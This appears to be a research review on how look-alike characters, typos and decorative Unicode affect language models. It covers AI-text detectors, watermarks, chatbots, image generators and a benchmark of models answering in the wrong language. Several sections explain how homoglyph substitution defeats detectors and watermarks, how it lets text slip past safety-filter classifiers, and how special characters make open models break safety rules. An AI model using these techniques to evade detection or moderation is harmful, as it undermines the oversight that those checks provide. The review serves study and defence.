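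The most recent comparison concerns typing errors, not homoglyphs. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, trained BERT and a pixel model called PIXEL to judge whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence follows from another, using 24,000 clean examples for each task. They then added errors to the test sentences. At the highest error rate, 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on the reviews and 23.7% on the sentence pairs, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. BERT's input also grew by almost 30% because misspelled words broke into more tokens, while PIXEL's shrank by about 1%.

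PIXEL got 65.7% right in a related test on clean English sentence pairs, while BERT got 76.8%, so much of PIXEL's advantage under noise offsets this deficit. PIXEL is also hard to train. When Tang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, from 0.00004 to 0.00005, the number of successful runs fell from nine out of ten to none. BERT succeeded every time at both settings.

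Both models classify text but cannot generate it. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes a generative model that draws each word as a separate picture, and reports better resistance to spelling noise. But the test relies on the assumption that a noisy sentence keeps the token boundaries of the clean one. The boundaries usually move, so the test left out the fragmentation that a homoglyph causes.

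### How fragments lower the probability of a text

Many detectors of AI-written text use *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(t_i | t₁, …, t_{i−1}) ]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2.

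In an example with invented numbers, a passage of four tokens ends in "doctor", and the tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The probability of the whole passage is their product, 0.04, and the perplexity is about 2.2. If the fragments d, о and ctor replace "doctor", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.2, the probability of the passage drops to 0.0000002 and the perplexity rises to about 13.

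*SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) attributes the rise in perplexity both to the larger number of tokens and to each altered token being less likely. The formula supports only the second explanation. More tokens lower the probability of the whole text, but perplexity is an average per token, so extra tokens raise it only if they are harder to predict than the rest. In the example, dividing by the original four tokens instead of the actual six would give a higher perplexity, about 47, so the larger token count makes the rise smaller.

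A language model usually picks likely tokens, so its text tends to have low perplexity, though not much lower than that of human writing. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, used the small model GPT-2 to score 200 texts and found an average perplexity of 40.0 for human writing and 30.2 for machine writing, with wide overlap. Homoglyphs scattered through a machine-written text can easily raise its perplexity by more than the difference between these averages, and a detector that relies on perplexity then classifies the text as human.

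### Seven detectors in 2024

Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors on five collections of text: student essays, news articles, stories, academic abstracts and watermarked texts. Each collection had 1,000 human and 1,000 AI-written samples. The researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters at random with look-alikes, or every character that had one, and ran both the originals and the altered copies through the detectors.

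They scored the detectors with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for no relation to the truth and −1 for always being wrong. The average on unaltered text was 0.64, the score a detector would get by judging 82% of both the human and the AI texts correctly. With 5% of the characters replaced, the average fell to 0.17, which corresponds to about 58% correct. At 20% it was 0.01, and with every possible character replaced it was −0.01.

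The choice of measure matters because many detectors ended up giving nearly every text the same label. If a detector labels every text AI-written, it finds all the AI texts, and half of its labels are correct. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines those two rates, is then 0.67, which looks respectable, but its Matthews coefficient is close to 0.

In one passage that Creo and Pudasaini analysed, replacing 10% of the characters changed the tokenisation 70% of the time. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Random replacement at that rate changes at least one letter in 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵). If each of those words breaks into three tokens and the others remain whole, the fragments make up 68% of the tokens in the new text.

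Binoculars, DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Ghostbuster all rely on token probabilities, which Ghostbuster takes from several weaker models and feeds into a classifier, but they failed in different ways. As more characters were changed, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT increasingly labelled the altered texts as human. DetectGPT and Ghostbuster did the same at first, then labelled almost everything as AI-written once enough characters had changed. DetectGPT's score temporarily recovered at intermediate rates of change because it was assigning both labels and got some right.

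Two other detectors, ArguGPT and one from OpenAI, use RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. They learn to separate human from AI text by example instead of calculating perplexity. ArguGPT's score fell to zero on all four collections when only 5% of characters were replaced. Creo and Pudasaini looked at the internal summaries that ArguGPT computes for academic abstracts. The unaltered human and AI texts formed two separate clusters, while the texts with 10% of their characters replaced formed a third that mixed both kinds and lay far from anything the classifier had learned to sort.

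The seventh method was a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that a generator adds to its own text. Before choosing each token, the generator uses the previous token to mark part of the vocabulary as "green", and then favours green tokens. The detector reconstructs the green lists and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share that chance alone would make green. Suppose γ is 0.5 and 140 of 200 tokens are green. Then z is 5.7, far beyond chance. After homoglyphs break up many words, the text might have 260 tokens, of which 60 still follow the pattern and contain 42 green ones. The other 200 would be green about half the time, for a total of 142, and z drops to 1.5. Breaking up one token can disturb two positions, since the next token's green list depends on it as well. In the experiment, the watermark detector's score was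 0.18 at 5% replacement and about zero at 10%.

### Why a newer detector stopped getting worse

Most of those detectors are old by 2026 standards. Creanga and Dinu repeated the test on a different RoBERTa classifier, trained on M4, a large collection of human and machine texts. At 20% substitution, the detection rate for machine-written text fell from 100% to 59%. Higher substitution rates made almost no difference. The second column below is a calculation for random replacement, and the others are Creanga and Dinu's results.

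| Characters replaced | Five-letter words affected (calculated) | Texts that escaped detection | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 41% | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 56% | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 67% | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 83% | 41% | 0.584 |

Putting the Latin letters back restored nearly all the detections, so the homoglyphs caused the drop. Creanga and Dinu think the homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones, for which the detector has no useful statistics, but they did not examine the tokens to test this. Unknown tokens are unlikely, because RoBERTa uses the same kind of byte-level tokeniser as GPT-2 and can represent any character. Rare combinations of fragments are still a good explanation for the drop, but they don't explain why it stops.

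Saturation may partly explain the plateau, because a second replacement adds little once a word has already been split. But saturation should flatten the curve gradually. Between replacement rates of 20% and 30%, the share of texts that escaped detection stayed at 41%, even though the average number of replacements per text rose from 60 to 89 and many more words would have been affected.

The detector scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and in every row the average score nearly equals the share of texts it caught. That would happen if almost every text scored close to 0 or 1. If so, some machine-written texts flip to "human" once enough letters change, and the rest still score close to 1 however many letters change.

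The second group could reflect a bias towards the label "machine", which the detector wrongly gave to 76.3% of unaltered human-written academic abstracts. When fragments remove the cues it normally uses, the detector may default to that label, or rely on features that homoglyphs leave intact, such as punctuation and length. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by running the detector on heavily altered human-written texts. If it also labelled about 59% of those as machine-written, its remaining detections would not distinguish machine text from human text. Creanga and Dinu report the homoglyph results only for machine-written texts.

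ArguGPT collapsed completely, which suggests that the plateau is specific to this detector and its training, not to RoBERTa in general. The height of the plateau is also uncertain. Another test in the same study, at the same decision threshold, gave an escape rate of 30%, but the study doesn't state how many characters were changed. The study also reports a perfect ranking of human and machine abstracts, despite the 76.3% false alarm rate and the lack of any threshold that worked well. With a perfect ranking, some threshold would separate the two groups, so these figures probably come from different samples.

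Creanga and Dinu also tried a method that ignores most of the wording and compares the sequence of verbs in a text, as a rough record of its events. At 30% substitution, the software that picks out the verbs failed outright on only 5.2% of texts. But the verbs it found before and after substitution had an overlap of 0.30 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. For two lists of equal length, this means that a little over half of the verbs changed, not 70% as the study concludes. The software gave no error message when it returned wrong verbs.

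### Small detectors and large generative models

These experiments show that a classifier trained on clean text can fail after a few invisible changes, and that high accuracy on ordinary text does not reveal this weakness. They are much weaker evidence about whether a large generative model can read the altered text. A detector judges who wrote a text from statistical patterns that fragmentation disturbs, while a model answering a question needs the meaning, which may survive. The model can assign the sequence d, о, ctor a tiny probability and still treat it as "doctor" in the rest of the sentence, much as a person can read a misprint they would never have predicted.

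Size is not the only difference. Binoculars runs on two versions of Falcon, a seven-billion-parameter model many times larger than a RoBERTa classifier. It still failed, because it uses only the probabilities that Falcon gives to the tokens. No one tested whether Falcon could identify what the altered texts were about.

When the task does require an answer, larger and better-trained models lose less accuracy on noisy text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser. On noisy English, which includes homoglyphs, typing errors and missing spaces, the model with 300 million parameters lost 0.20 in accuracy, the one with one billion lost 0.15 and the one with seven billion lost 0.09. Qwen3-8B, a commercial model with far more training, lost nothing on the same questions, although the small model with Qwen's tokeniser lost 0.16.

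Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more than size or training. Their results support this for ornamental letters, where the three Llama models lost between 0.57 and 0.60 regardless of size. For noisy English, size or training seems to matter more than the tokeniser. But the commercial models differ from the controlled ones in many ways, and the questions are simple enough that a model may need to recognise only one or two words to answer them.

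The weakness of small classifiers still matters to users of large models, because developers often put a small classifier in front of a large model to block harmful requests. The 2025 paper *TokenBreak* pointed out that a filter and the model behind it may process the same altered text differently because their tokenisers differ.

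## Tests of chatbots and image generators on text with look-alike letters

Altered words look improbable to a detector, but a chatbot only has to interpret them. Researchers test this by giving a model the same question in ordinary and altered letters, then counting correct answers, misreadings and refusals. Refusals need a separate count because a model that declines to answer may still have read the text correctly. Researchers also need the score on the ordinary version, since a model that often fails there will fail on altered text for reasons unrelated to the letters.

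The alterations differ in what they demand of a model:

| Change | "cat" becomes | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| One near-identical letter | cаt (Cyrillic а) | which word the remaining letters belong to |
| A decorative alphabet | ⓒⓐⓣ | that circled letters stand for plain ones |
| Respelling by sound | кэт | how Cyrillic letters are pronounced |

A reader can't tell the Cyrillic а from the Latin a, reads ⓒⓐⓣ with little effort, and understands кэт only after learning some Cyrillic. Test results for one kind of change may therefore not apply to the others.

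### Fifteen models in 2024

Daniel and Pal (2024), in *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, asked 15 models "Can you understand me?" in 38 character sets, including bold and circled letters, upside-down text, Braille, and English spelled in Japanese characters. They classed every outcome as a misunderstanding, a hallucination (an invented or misleading answer), or a breach of the model's safety rules, with no category for a correct answer. A model usually has to understand a request before it can break its rules to fulfil it, so misunderstandings and hallucinations together give a rough count of failed readings.

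| Model | Did not understand | Hallucinated | Failed readings out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 21 | 16 | 37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | 6 | 37 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Many wrong answers reflected where the characters usually appear. Mathematicians use "blackboard bold" capitals such as ℝ for sets of numbers, and Llama 2 treated a question in that alphabet as linear algebra. Fullwidth letters are common in Japanese text, and Gemma 7B responded to them in a mix of English and Japanese. Flag emojis are made of pairs of special letters called *regional indicators*, and Phi-3 responded to those letters with a list of countries. GPT-4 could identify a bold Greek alpha on its own but couldn't read a Greek greeting in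 the same bold letters.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its counts are approximate. The table by model lists 184 hallucinations and the table by character set lists 203, although both cover the same 570 outcomes. A four-word question also gives a model very little context.

### Contracts with altered letters

Newer models did far better on longer documents. *The new DDoS*, by paultendo, describes an informal test, not peer reviewed, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were asked to summarise a contract clause by clause and list its financial risks. Both models recalled all 23 clauses with zero, three or twelve letters altered. Sonnet found an average of 26.2 of the 30 risk terms in the clean contract, 22.0 with three letters altered and 28.0 with twelve. The dip is probably chance, since the score was highest with twelve letters altered, but five runs per version are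 too few to be sure.

A harder version replaced "not" with "поŧ", two Cyrillic letters followed by a Latin t with a bar. A model that skipped the word would have misread a consultant's unlimited liability as limited. Neither model made this mistake in five runs. paultendo then replaced 57% of the contract's lower-case letters, and both models still read the liability clause correctly in all three runs. They also correctly interpreted all 28 uses of "not" in hospital discharge instructions with 54% of the lower-case letters replaced.

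GPT-5.2 corrected the altered words without mentioning them, while Sonnet warned about them in four of five runs. When paultendo asked directly about signs of tampering, both models found the substitutions. Unreported substitutions can cause problems later. A lawyer who searches the file for "liability" will miss an altered spelling that the chatbot read correctly, and a screen reader may mispronounce the altered "not" in a medical instruction.

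When paultendo instead left the contract intact and put blocks of look-alike gibberish before and after it, Sonnet refused every time, and these were the only refusals. GPT-5.2 still recalled all 23 clauses.

Like the font scores, these results come from a single developer who offers related software and who also wrote the test documents. Many of the replacements match plain letters only in Apple's Geneva font, so a reader would notice them in other fonts. The test also can't show how well small models handle the replacements, because the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled only 10 of the 23 clauses even in the clean contract.

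### What altered text costs

Companies that offer models over the internet usually charge by the token, so fragmented words cost more. With GPT-5.2, the clean contract took 881 tokens. The version with 16 altered words took 961, or 9% more, and the version with 57% of its lower-case letters replaced took 4,567, more than five times as many as the clean one. paultendo calls this "Denial of Spend", because a customer could run up the costs of a document-checking service without sending an unusual amount of text.

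The fivefold increase applies only to the input. The service also pays for the model's answer, which needn't get longer, so the total bill rises by a smaller factor. A long document could also exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once.

Text that takes more tokens isn't necessarily harder for a model to read. In *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, an English test of common misconceptions, in three spellings: ordinary English, the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA, which linguists use to write down sounds), and Cyrillic. They also respelled the instructions and the two possible answers. The token counts below are calculated from the average prompt lengths.

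| Spelling | "myths" | Tokens per prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | myths | about 70 | 91.1% |
| Phonetic alphabet | mɪθs | about 239 | 90.5% |
| Cyrillic | митс | about 122 | 82.9% |

The phonetic spelling used the most tokens but barely lowered the model's accuracy. The Cyrillic spelling used half as many tokens and lowered the score by 8 percentage points. If splitting the text into more tokens were the main obstacle, the phonetic spelling should have done worst.

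Thureck and Rüdian suggest that models store knowledge partly by script, so an English question in Cyrillic letters may not reach everything the model knows from English text. A simpler explanation is the conversion itself, which left the Cyrillic questions with less information than the phonetic ones. Russian Cyrillic has no letter for the English "th", and the respelling turned it into t or d, so "thin" and "tin" would both become тин. A reversible, letter-by-letter conversion would help separate the two explanations.

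A score of 82.9% is still well above the 50% that guessing would give. But TruthfulQA is well known, and GPT-5.2 may have seen its questions during training. If so, it only had to recognise them, which is easier than reading new ones.

### Homework questions that models got wrong

Other studies report failures on a scale that is hard to reconcile with the contract test. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted homework that students couldn't simply paste into a chatbot. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, they tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course.

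Swapping letters alone mostly failed to confuse the models. They answered standard textbook questions even when nearly every character had changed, and they filled in a missing word without comment. Alexander and colleagues therefore reworded many of the questions to include a number that isn't in the textbook version. They then looked for a character that people read as that number but the chatbot couldn't identify when asked. They put that character into the question.

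In one textbook problem, students must decide whether they can measure 4 gallons using jugs that hold 8, 5 and 3 gallons. The researchers replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A student would read "6-gallon jug", but Gemini solved the original problem with the 8-gallon jug, apparently using the number it had learned from the textbook version.

Alexander and colleagues kept changing each question until the model got it wrong, which makes their results less impressive. They succeeded with every question, after an average of 1.5 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.7 with Gemini. The number of altered characters ranged from 0 to 10, so a model got at least one question wrong without any look-alikes. The study doesn't report the models' scores on the reworded questions in plain characters, so it can't separate the effect of the look-alikes from that of the rewording. It also doesn't report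 which versions of the models were tested.

Some of the errors are slight. In one question, students had to decide whether the product of 7x and y is irrational, where x is a nonzero rational number and y is irrational. When the 7 was disguised, ChatGPT proved the result for xy instead. The answer is the same, and adding that 7x is also a nonzero rational number is enough to correct the proof.

### Decorative words in otherwise plain text

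*TinyAttack* (Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu, 2026) tested five decorative text styles of the kind people use on social media. Performance fell by 29% to 92% in open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Closed models from the Gemini and GPT families were not generally protected, with drops of 6% to 88.5%.

In a smaller study, *Style Attack Disguise*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the text has to change. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B classify the mood or emotion of short texts. In the light version of the attack, they decorated the most important words one after another until the model changed its classification or they reached 25 attempts. In the strong version, they decorated every word in a single attempt. The light version succeeded in 88% to 99% of cases, more often than the strong one.

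Zhang and colleagues think that heavy decoration makes the unusual letters easier for the model to detect, so it recovers the original text. The light version had the advantage of repeated attempts, but that can't explain the whole difference. It had the same advantage against DistilBERT, a much smaller and older model, yet the heavy version did much better there, with 87% against 44% on one of the two tasks.

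However, a changed classification is weak evidence that a model misread the text. One of the tasks has five grades, from very negative to very positive, and a shift of one grade counts as a success. A model can read every word of a review correctly and still rate "positive" and "very positive" as almost equally likely.

### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the gap. In 2024, the strongest models could read most of the decorative alphabets that the small ones could not, and the models in the decorative-word test had only seven or eight billion parameters. But ChatGPT and Gemini failed on disguised digits, and the wide range of results among closed models in *TinyAttack* also suggests that size is not the only cause. Sarabamoun (2025) studied whether models keep to safety rules in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, and found that seven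 open models broke them in 18.5% to 85.5% of attempts on average, with no consistent relation to size.

The share of altered characters is a poor predictor of whether a model will misread a text. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet coped with a contract in which more than half of the lower-case letters had changed, while a single altered digit misled Gemini. More changes can even help. When Alexander and colleagues replaced all four 1s in a sum with a character that looks like a 7, ChatGPT read the character as π throughout and worked out the sum correctly in terms of π. When they replaced only one, ChatGPT replied that some symbols hadn't displayed properly and solved the textbook version.

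Rare characters seem harder. None of the 15 models tested in 2024 could read Japanese characters in circles or the eight-dot form of Braille, while Daniel and Pal found in preliminary tests that even most small models could read the phonetic alphabet. But GPT-5.2 and Sonnet correctly read the letters in the contract test that came from Deseret, an obscure nineteenth-century alphabet for English. A rare character therefore causes few problems for a strong model if the rest of the text makes its meaning clear.

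Context is the best explanation. If one letter of "liability" changes, eight remain, and the rest of the clause also points to the word. Hardly any word except "not" makes sense between "shall" and "be limited". Context doesn't identify a digit in the same way, because a jug could hold either 6 or 8 gallons. If the model can't identify the digit, it may substitute the wrong one from a similar text it has memorized.

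The contract test doesn't cover this case, because paultendo replaced only letters and left amounts such as a $10,000 liability cap in plain digits. A contract with a disguised digit in the cap would be a better test of the danger, particularly if the original amount were too unusual for the model to guess.

Differences in how researchers chose and scored their examples widen the gap further. In the contract test, they used a fixed set of documents and counted correct readings. In the homework and decorative-word tests, they searched for changes that worked and stopped when they found one. These two tests show that such changes exist and are easy to find, but they do not measure how often a model would misread altered text that nobody had tailored to fool it.

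### One foreign letter in an image prompt

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) showed in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* that changing a single letter in a prompt can shift the images made by DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion toward a particular culture. When they replaced the Latin A in the DALL-E 2 prompt "A city in bright sunshine" with the identical-looking Greek capital, the pictures changed from cities in various styles to Greek ones, two of which resembled Athens. In "A photo of an actress", they replaced the o in "of" with similar characters from Korean, Arabic and the Indian script Oriya, and the women's faces, clothes and jewellery changed to match stereotypes of those cultures.

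To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion, Struppek and colleagues wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects, and generated ten pictures from each prompt with and without a foreign character. A separate program scored how well each picture matched a description that named the culture, such as "a small Greek town". The *relative bias* is the average increase in that score:

relative bias = (1/N) Σ (s′_i − s_i) / s_i

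Here N is the number of comparisons, s_i is the score without the foreign character, and s′_i is the score with it. For example, if the score rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 25%. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, and the Korean one had a strong effect on people. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker but still noticeable effect.

In these measurements, the foreign character stood alone between two words, where a user might notice it. The evidence for hidden replacements, in which a look-alike takes the place of a letter, comes from sample pictures like the Greek city. The researchers showed all four pictures that DALL-E 2 returned for each prompt rather than picking the best one, but the sample is still small.

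Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the *text encoder*, the part of an image generator that turns the prompt into numbers. Both generators used a version of CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions from the web. They tested whether CLIP associates the characters of five scripts with words for the matching cultures, and found that it did for all five, with differences of 1.1 to 1.9 standard deviations. An encoder trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association.

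A likely reason is that CLIP's training captions were mostly English, so Greek letters appeared mainly beside pictures of Greek subjects. In the training data of an encoder trained on much more Greek text, the letters also appear in sentences about everyday subjects. This suggests that multilingual training would make image generators less sensitive to single letters. But the test examined only the numbers the encoder produces, and confirming the effect would require generating pictures with such an encoder.

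The association also depends on the model. The letter ọ, an o with a dot below, occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages. It led DALL-E 2 to draw Vietnamese subjects and Stable Diffusion to draw African ones.

When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen-Image, a newer generator, for a cat but spelled "cat" in decorative letters, the regional indicators used for flag emojis, it produced pictures related to flags. Phi-3 had made the same connection when it answered those letters with a list of countries. The Qwen-Image result is a single example and not a replication of the 2022 study, because the most important word was visibly changed. *Style Attack Disguise* also reports that decorative letters made CosyVoice, a program that reads text aloud, distort the neighbouring words as well.

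### Chatbots that read text from pictures

A chatbot that reads text from a picture, like the pixel-based models described earlier, can't tell apart letters that the font draws identically. It has trouble with marks that are visible but easy to overlook. *Diacritics* (nickboucher, 2021) provides code that misleads text-recognition software by adding accent marks to letters. People tend to ignore stray accents, but the software has to classify each one as part of the letter or not.

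Many Chinese characters differ only slightly. In 未 ("not yet"), the upper horizontal line is shorter than the lower one, while in 末 ("end") it is longer. As text they are two different inputs, but a chatbot that receives a photograph has to detect which line is longer. The chatbot tests described above all used text, so they can't show how often chatbots confuse such characters in images. A useful test would present each character both alone and in a sentence, because the sentence often rules out one reading and could hide a visual mistake.

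## Benchmarks of models answering in the wrong language

A chatbot can understand a question correctly and still answer in a language the user didn't want. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, named this failure language confusion and showed that it can affect a whole answer, part of one, or a single word. Llama 3 70B responded entirely in English to a Japanese request for a text about rowing exercise. Mixtral 8x7B began a Chinese answer about the uses of oil and switched to German partway through. Command R inserted the English word "would" into a Korean lesson on digital citizenship.

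### Two kinds of request and three pass rates

Marchisio and colleagues' Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each of its 2,600 *monolingual* prompts is a question in one of these languages and doesn't specify the language of the answer, because someone who asks in Korean presumably wants a reply in Korean. The 4,500 *cross-lingual* prompts are in English and request an answer in one of the other 14 languages, for example "Reply in Turkish".

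Most of the prompts come from existing collections. Marchisio and colleagues removed questions that call for a one-word answer, a list, code or equations, because language identification works poorly on such text. They also removed questions about American presidents, brands and national parks, because a good Hindi answer to those may contain English names. The scores therefore apply to ordinary prose, not to all chatbot requests.

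Each model wrote up to 100 tokens per prompt. A program split the answer into lines and passed every line of more than four words to fastText, a language identification tool. One line in the wrong language is enough to fail the whole answer. The *line-level pass rate* is

LPR = answers with no wrong-language line / all answers

Answers that pass this test then go through a check for stray words, which gives the *word-level pass rate*:

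WPR = answers with no wrong-language word / answers that passed the line test

The *language confusion pass rate* combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low:

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English and one in flawless Arabic. Only the Arabic answer reaches the word check, so the WPR is a misleading 100%. The LPR is 1%, and the combined rate is 2%.

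Multiplying the LPR by the WPR gives the share of answers with no detected errors. The combined rate (LCPR) is easy to mistake for that share, but it can be higher. If 10 of 100 answers contain a line in the wrong language and 9 of the other 90 contain a stray word, the LPR, WPR and LCPR are all 90%, but only 81 answers have no detected errors.

### The scores of 2024

The models below are the versions their developers trained to follow instructions. All of them are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as history.

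| Model | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR, complex prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% | 50.5% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 82.1% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% | 89.6% |

Llama 3 failed mostly by answering in English. Its pass rate was 98.3% on Spanish questions but only 31% on German ones and zero on Korean ones. The *base* version, which Meta had trained only to continue text, passed nearly all the Korean questions, so the model had learned Korean. The base version averaged about 95% over all languages, roughly twice the instruction-trained version's average. Marchisio and colleagues blame instruction training that used mostly English examples. Llama 3.1's jump to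 99.0% suggests that developers can largely fix the monolingual problem when they work on it.

The comparison favors the base models, though, because the most natural continuation of a Korean question is more Korean text. On the cross-lingual prompts, where the text so far is English, the base version of Command R passed only 1.1% of the time. The pass rates also don't measure the quality of the answers. When given a question in another language, this base model often translated it instead of answering, and a translation into the requested language would pass.

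Command R+ has the best cross-lingual score. Its developer, Cohere, is also where Marchisio and colleagues built the benchmark, so the company's engineers had more reason than most to work on this failing. Cohere's August 2024 update to the smaller Command R raised that model's cross-lingual score from 68.1% to 93.1%.

### Complicated requests

Every model in the table did worst on the prompts that the researchers call complex. In one of these, the model must extract the statistical techniques from a text, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise the text in 100 words, all in Turkish. The median length of the complex prompts is 159 words, compared with 15 and 18 in the other two cross-lingual collections.

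Marchisio and colleagues divided the complex prompts into thirds by length, found no clear pattern, and concluded that complexity matters more than length. Their figures are less conclusive. GPT-4 passed 89.3% of the prompts in the shortest third, but 72.9% and 71.8% in the other two. Command R and the original Command R+ also did best on the shortest prompts, but did better on the longest third than the middle one. Each third has only about 33 prompts per language, so a few awkward prompts could produce such differences.

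The position of the language instruction mattered for some models. Command R passed about 86% of the time when a separate sentence such as "Reply in French" came at the start or end of the prompt, but 69% of the time when the instruction was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". GPT-4's pass rate hardly differed between the two.

### Random choices at uncertain points

Raising the temperature mainly increased the number of stray words. Command R's monolingual WPR fell from 97.2% at a temperature of 0 to 86.5% at 1. (The text of the study gives 83.5% at 1, but the scores for the six languages average 86.5%.) Japanese and Chinese fell the most, to about 75% each, while Arabic stayed at 95.9%. The monolingual LPR fell only from 98.8% to 96.8%.

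The models used *nucleus sampling*, which chooses randomly from only the most probable tokens. The program adds up the probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total reaches a set level, here 75%, and ignores the remaining tokens. In the earlier Indonesian example with invented scores, *karena* has a probability of 79% at a temperature of 1. This already exceeds 75%, so the program ignores every other token, including the Malay word *kerana*. At a temperature of 2, the probability of *karena* falls to 59%, so the program also considers *kerana* and would choose it about one time in three.

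Marchisio and colleagues found nine places in 15 Chinese answers by Command R where the model switched to English, and they call these places *confusion points*. The nucleus, the set of likely tokens from which the next one is sampled, held 3.56 tokens on average at these points and 1.61 elsewhere. Nine cases are few, but they are consistent with the idea that stray words appear where several continuations are likely.

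Random sampling can't explain most of the cross-lingual failures. Command R still failed on 32% of the cross-lingual prompts at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most probable token.

### Small models in 2026

*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark's Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts on four open models released in 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B. It replaced fastText with a check of every character. An answer passes if all its words are written in the wanted language's characters, with exceptions such as web addresses, units and capitalised names. The paper scored the answers twice, once accepting any amount of English and once counting English as an error.

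| Prompts | English accepted | English counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 96.1% | 83.5% |
| Cross-lingual | 93.7% | 43.9% |

Both columns are defensible. Many Korean writers use English technical terms, so the strict count marks some normal writing as wrong. The lenient count accepts answers entirely in English to Korean requests, which were the most common failure in 2024.

On the monolingual prompts, 99.65% of words passed the strict check, so most failed answers probably contained only a few English words. On the cross-lingual prompts, only 78% passed, which suggests long stretches of English. Some of that English may be reasoning, since Choo and colleagues had the models work through every task step by step.

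The lenient column shows that about 6% of the cross-lingual answers contained characters that belong to neither English nor the intended language. In one answer to a Korean prompt, Llama 3.1 8B included Ukrainian words.

These percentages are not line-level pass rates, so comparing them with the 2024 table would be misleading. The models also have only four to eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. They do show that language confusion persisted in widely used open models after Llama 3.1 70B had shown almost none on the monolingual test.

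### Language confusion entropy

A pass rate treats one wrong line and twenty wrong lines as the same failure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a graded measure, *language confusion entropy*, and used it to study whether confusion follows the similarity of languages. A detector labels every line or word of the output, and p is the share that each language receives. The score is

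H = −Σ (1 − p) log p − Σ p log p

The first sum runs over the expected languages and the second over the unexpected ones. Chen and colleagues describe H as a measure of the model's uncertainty, but p comes from the finished text. It is, for instance, the share of lines in German, not the model's confidence that it should write German.

The measure gives a worse score when the wrong lines are spread over several languages than when they are all in one. Suppose German is expected, and 80% of the lines are German, 10% French and 10% Spanish. Using natural logarithms, German contributes 0.2 × 0.223 = 0.045, and French and Spanish each contribute 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total of 0.51. If all the wrong lines are French, French contributes 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 and the total is 0.37, even though the share of German is the same.

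The measure's definition has no rule for an answer entirely in one wrong language. If German was expected but every line is French, French contributes 1 × log 1, which is 0. German has a share of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A program that skips absent languages gives the answer a score of 0, the same as an answer entirely in German. One that replaces zero with a tiny number such as 0.0000000001 gives it about 23.

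The formula has a larger problem on cross-lingual prompts, where Chen and colleagues count both the requested language and the language of the instruction as expected. When an English instruction asks for a German answer, the formula treats the two languages alike, so an answer wholly in English gets the same score as one wholly in German, however the program handles zeros. The table applies the formula to mixtures of the two languages.

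| Lines in German | Lines in English | Score if only German is expected | Score if both are expected |
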